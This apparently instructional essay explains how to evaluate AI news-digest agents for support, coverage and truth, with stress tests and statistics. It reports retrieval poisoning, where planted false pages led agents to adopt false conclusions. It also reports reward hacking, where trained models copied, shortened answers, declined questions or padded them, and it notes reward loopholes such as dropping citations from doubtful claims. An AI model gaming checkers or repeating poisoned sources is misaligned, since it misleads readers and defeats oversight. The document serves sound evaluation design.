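Suppose two agents each write 1,000 claims. The first makes 20 trivial errors, such as a wrong middle initial. The second makes five serious ones, such as naming the wrong person as a suspect. The second has the lower error rate, 0.5% compared with 2%, but most editors would rather publish the first agent's work.

Weighting errors by severity can correct this, but the result depends on the weights. If a serious error counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the first agent scores 20 and the second 50. If it counts three times as much, the second agent scores 15 and wins. No study can determine the right ratio, so the evaluator should fix it before the test and also publish the number of errors in each class.

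The truth verdict helps to set the class. An unsupported claim that is true still fails the support test, but it usually does less damage than a false one.

### Coverage

To score coverage, editors have to list what a digest should contain before they see any output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, divide such lists into required and optional points. Required points are worth 80% of the score, and optional points count only when all the required ones are present. A digest with four of five required points scores 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64, however many optional points it includes. A digest with all five required points and one of two optional points scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9.

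For news, the required points should include denials and withdrawals. A digest that reports an accusation but not that the police have dropped it would then lose marks, even if it passed the support check.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards, and the results show why support alone is a bad target:

| What training rewarded | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
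|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The model rewarded only for support during training became much more reliable, but its coverage fell by more than a quarter. Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect.

If a publisher needs a single score, the harmonic mean of support and coverage is safer than their ordinary average. A digest with 100% support and 10% coverage averages 55%, but its harmonic mean is 18%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a weighted harmonic mean for training, because rewarding coverage alone allowed answers full of low-quality content.

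### Five stress tests

A random sample of ordinary digests may contain no stock splits and no withdrawn articles. The evaluator has to create such situations deliberately, and the public failures described earlier suggest five:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Right behaviour | Wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | Asks about a plausible group that doesn't exist | The agent reports that it found nothing. | It describes the group's activities. |
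| Refused page | Blocks the main article but leaves its headline in the search results | It finds another source or states that it could not read the article. | It cites the article for details it never saw. |
| Corrupted data feed | Inserts an earthquake with a future date or a share price unadjusted for a split | It holds the story and tells an editor why. | It publishes the story or quietly changes the figure. |
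| False premise | Changes one detail in a question about a real story | It corrects the detail and then answers. | It accepts the detail. |
| Story corrected after retrieval | Replaces a page with a corrected version after the agent has read it | It reopens its sources before publishing and updates the claim. If the digest is already out, it issues a visible correction. | It publishes the old claim with a link to the new page. |

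Each test needs a matching case in which the story or question is sound, such as one about a small group that does exist or a company whose shares really have collapsed. Otherwise an agent that held every story and rejected every question would get full marks.

An agent can't always detect corrupted data. If a sports feed gives the wrong result for a match and the agent has no other source to check, the mistake should lower its truth score but not its support score.

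For the missing-source test, the evaluator must be sure that no source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions with no correct citation, so he or she searched four databases of research and court cases for similar titles. A second check rejected any candidate too close in meaning to a real work. A newsroom could do the same with its archive and a business register.

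The wording of the request can also affect how often a model invents citations. Naboulsi compared models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in the post-trained models but not in most of the others. The difference between the two groups was 41.5 percentage points across 15 versions. These were open models without search tools, so an agent that can look things up may do better. The missing-source test is still worth running twice, once with and once without an instruction to cite several sources.

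### What one false document can do

A corrupted source may also be a well-written page that is wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested agents against such pages on 100 research tasks. For each task, they had a model write documents supporting a false conclusion and added these to the agents' search results. They tested two open-source systems with three language models each, and counted a failure only when the report presented the false conclusion as its own.

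| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No false document | 0% |
| One false document | 54.7% |
| Three, written like research papers | 61.0% |
| Three, written like news articles | 44.0% |
| Inserted before the research began | 40.5% |
| Inserted just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

A false page is most dangerous when it reaches the agent late in its research, presumably because the agent does no further research that could turn up contrary evidence. Breaking news often arrives late, so a news evaluation should insert its false page at several stages of the research.

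The researchers kept only documents that all five screening models, which had web search, rejected as false. Three of those models later ran the agents. An agent may therefore fail to question a page that its model would reject if asked directly.

The researchers tried two defences on one of the systems, and neither was enough. Without them, the adoption rate was 60–76%, depending on the model. An instruction to verify the evidence reduced it to 37–57%, and a second agent that rechecked the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again.

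These percentages apply once an agent encounters a persuasive false page, and the study does not estimate how often that happens on the open web. But they show why truth needs a separate score from faithfulness, since a report that adopts the false conclusion and cites the planted page is completely faithful to its source.

Planted errors are also easy to grade. The judge model only had to decide whether a report endorsed one known falsehood, and it agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of 300 reports. Judges do far worse when asked whether an arbitrary web page supports an arbitrary claim.

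### How many claims to check

A low error rate per claim can still spoil many digests. If a share p of claims is unsupported and a digest makes n claims, the chance that it contains at least one unsupported claim is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of claims are unsupported and each digest contains 20 claims, 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, of digests will contain at least one unsupported claim. This assumes that errors are independent. If they always came in pairs, because one misread article spoils two claims, only 20% of digests would be affected. For 95% of digests to be free of unsupported claims, the error rate would have to be about 0.26%, or one claim in 390.

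A small sample can't establish a rate that low, even if it contains no errors. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 sound claims would occur about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. So when an evaluator checks n claims and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a check of 300 claims finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.26% would take almost 1,200 claims without an error. Similarly, if an agent completes 50 runs of a stress test without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

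These limits hold only if the claims are sampled at random and the checker misses nothing. If the checker catches only 80% of unsupported claims, the limit for 300 claims rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Taking all 300 claims from 15 digests would also give weaker evidence than taking one from each of 300 digests, because claims in the same digest often share a source.

Comparing two agents takes more work because an evaluator needs about 1,140 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%.

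### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a judge model does the checking, the share of claims it flags is not the share that are unsupported. Let s be the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. If p is the true rate of unsupported claims, the judge flags a share q:

> q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

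> p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones and flags 10% of all claims. The estimated share of unsupported claims is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 are unsupported and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 sound claims, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

The estimate is very sensitive to f. If the 5% came from a test in which the judge flagged ten of 200 claims known to be sound, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2.7% to 9%, and the estimate of unsupported claims would fall from 9.4% to 1.4% across that range. Labelling more sound claims would narrow the range and may be a better use of time than running the judge on more digests.

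Real judges can be much stricter than the one in this example. In the test with deliberately altered claims, Leung and colleagues found that their eight judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crudest, but also between 18% and 47% of the good citations. If judges rejected good citations that often on news and caught 95% of unsupported claims, an agent with a true rate of 2% unsupported claims would appear to have a rate between 20% and 48%.

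The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the agent's text as on the labelled examples. If the result is negative, the rates probably differ or the samples are too small. The correction applies only to the total, so someone still has to read the flagged claims to find out which are wrong.

### When the score becomes a training target

Developers can use the same scores to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In September 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters this way (*DR.CREDIT*). Of the reward for the final report, 70% depends on a list of required content, 15% on citations, and 15% on format, length and the number of searches.

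Forty percent of the citation reward depends on whether each reference points to a page the agent opened, and 60% on whether the page supports the claim. For each claim, a judge model rates how well the cited pages support it together and what share of them support it individually. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two. If a claim cites three pages and only one supports it, the score is 2 × (1 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5, so adding useless citations lowers the score.

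This reward has two apparent weaknesses. The judge scores only the passages that the agent has marked with a citation, so the agent could raise its average by deleting the citation from a doubtful claim. The judge that marks the required content sees the report but not its sources. If there are ten equally weighted points, an invented statistic that this judge accepted could add 0.07 to the reward. One unsupported citation among 20 would lower the reward by only 0.15 × 0.6 × 1/20 = 0.0045, about a sixteenth as much.

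The published results do not show whether the agent learned to exploit either weakness, because they cover report quality and not citation accuracy. The agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained on the same reward without credit for individual research steps.

The judge's instructions also affect which errors an agent is penalised for. Dr.Credit's judge gives full marks only if the sources support every important part of a claim, including qualifiers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which supplied the training questions, has a similar citation reward, but its judge may call a statement fully supported when the source supports most of the information. It could therefore pass a claim that leaves out the source's "may".

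### Evidence that models learn to please the checker

The clearest evidence comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B a question and some passages, and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. They then tried to prevent cheating in two common ways, by limiting how far the model could drift from its original behaviour and by penalising copied text.

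| Training | Sentences supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a limit on drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The support score rose every time while the answers became less useful. With the plain reward, the model copied short passages and wrote little else. When copying was penalised, it declined most questions and filled its answers with sentences such as "The song was released", which the question alone supported.

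Copying is faithful to the source, and a news agent should copy quotations exactly. But when a model copies, a high faithfulness score does not show whether it can describe a source accurately in its own words, which is most of what a summary requires.

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to credit a sentence only if the model wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%. A news version would need an exception for quotations, perhaps with a separate test that they match the source exactly.

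Other models learned to add material that was true but irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found such filler in about two fifths of long answers, and one method's reward rose with the amount of filler. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding accuracy alone raised the share of accurate claims by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised that preference rate to 54.4% and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy.

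The documented tricks are therefore copying, brevity, empty sentences and filler. An agent might also cite only the easy claims, but none of these experiments measured that. Counting every uncited claim as unsupported removes the incentive to do this.

### Separate checkers and hidden audits

The model that trains an agent should not also grade it. Pham and colleagues measured errors with a judge from a different model family, which they never used in training, and had people confirm that errors fell. In Dr.Credit, by contrast, one model extracted the text of web pages, graded the reports and checked the citations during training. If it dropped a qualifier when extracting a page and then checked the claim against its own extract, the check would not catch the error.

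The judge also needs to be tested again after a model has been trained on its rewards. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that its judge was right on 95.1% of 164 citation-based criteria, but the examples came from a model whose name indicates that it had been trained on demonstrations and not yet on the judge's rewards. Such a model has had no chance to learn what the judge overlooks.

A hidden human audit can reveal whether training has made the agent's summaries more faithful to their sources. Each month, editors could check 300 random claims without telling the developers which ones or using the results for training. If the training judge's score rises from 80% to 95% while the editors' score stays at 80%, the agent has learned to score well with the judge without becoming more faithful.

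People need help to check claims well. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level expertise working alone judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims correctly. The researchers then had an automated checker submit evidence whenever it disagreed with an existing label, and an expert decided whether to change the label. After four rounds of this, accuracy reached 90.9%. Auditors who see a checker's evidence may defer to it, so the sample should include some planted errors to test whether the auditors are still reading the sources.

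### Cost

Thorough evaluation can be expensive. CompareDR used at least 688 million tokens on 360 reports, or about 1.9 million per report, mostly to compare reports with one another. Checking sources took about 300,000 tokens per report, or 60 cents at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens.

A news digest is cheaper to check. Comparing each of 20 claims with five complete articles would use about 150,000 tokens and cost about 30 cents. At a minute and a half per claim, the monthly audit of 300 claims would take one editor seven and a half hours.

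Newsrooms can also check a larger share of risky claims, provided that they weight each group of claims by its share of the agent's output. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 are quotations or accusations. Editors check all 1,000 and find 20 unsupported. They also check a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find three unsupported, which implies about 90 in that group. The overall estimate is 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%. Dividing the 23 errors by the 1,300 checks would give 1.8%, which is too high because risky claims make up more of the sample than of the agent's output.

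### Paywalled sources

CompareDR's judge had instructions not to count an unreadable source against a claim, but an audit found cases where it had marked reports down for that reason. Rather than relying on the instruction alone, software should therefore mark such claims "could not check" before the judge sees them.

The evaluator can then report a range. If 80 of 100 claims are supported, eight are unsupported and 12 are uncheckable, support is between 80% and 92%. Leaving out the 12 would give 91% (80 of 88), but an agent could then improve its score by citing pages that the checker can't read. Editors with subscriptions should check a sample of these claims by hand. Better still, the agent can save the text it read, if the publisher's licence allows it.

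### Disagreement over what counts as support

Careful readers disagree about whether "several" supports "many", and about whether a headline is enough to support a claim. Models disagree as well. Leung and colleagues' labelling models were supposed to give a pass or a fail, but in 29% of the cases where they disagreed, at least one gave half marks.

A "partly supported" label makes such cases visible. The evaluator can then calculate a strict score, in which they fail, and a lenient one, in which they pass. If one agent beats another on both, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice between them. If the agents rank differently on the two scores, editors have to decide which scoring rule suits their readers.

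Labels should also be open to revision, as in DeepFact. But if evaluators change a label, they have to rescore earlier agents, or an apparent improvement may come only from the new labels.

### Conclusions that no single source states

A good digest sometimes contains a fact that no single article states. An agent might read four local reports and write, "Three of the county's four councils have raised water charges this year." This is useful journalism, but a checker that compares the sentence with each source separately would reject it.

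Dr.Credit's formula may penalise claims that need more than one page to support them. If the judge assesses each page individually and counts only full support, a claim that needs two pages gets zero for individual support. The harmonic mean is then also zero, even though the two pages together prove the claim. Training on such a score would discourage an agent from combining sources.

The evaluator should ask the agent to list the facts behind each conclusion and cite a source for each fact. The checker first tests those facts, then tests whether the conclusion follows from them. For the water charges, the checker would confirm what each of the four councils decided and count how many raised their charges.
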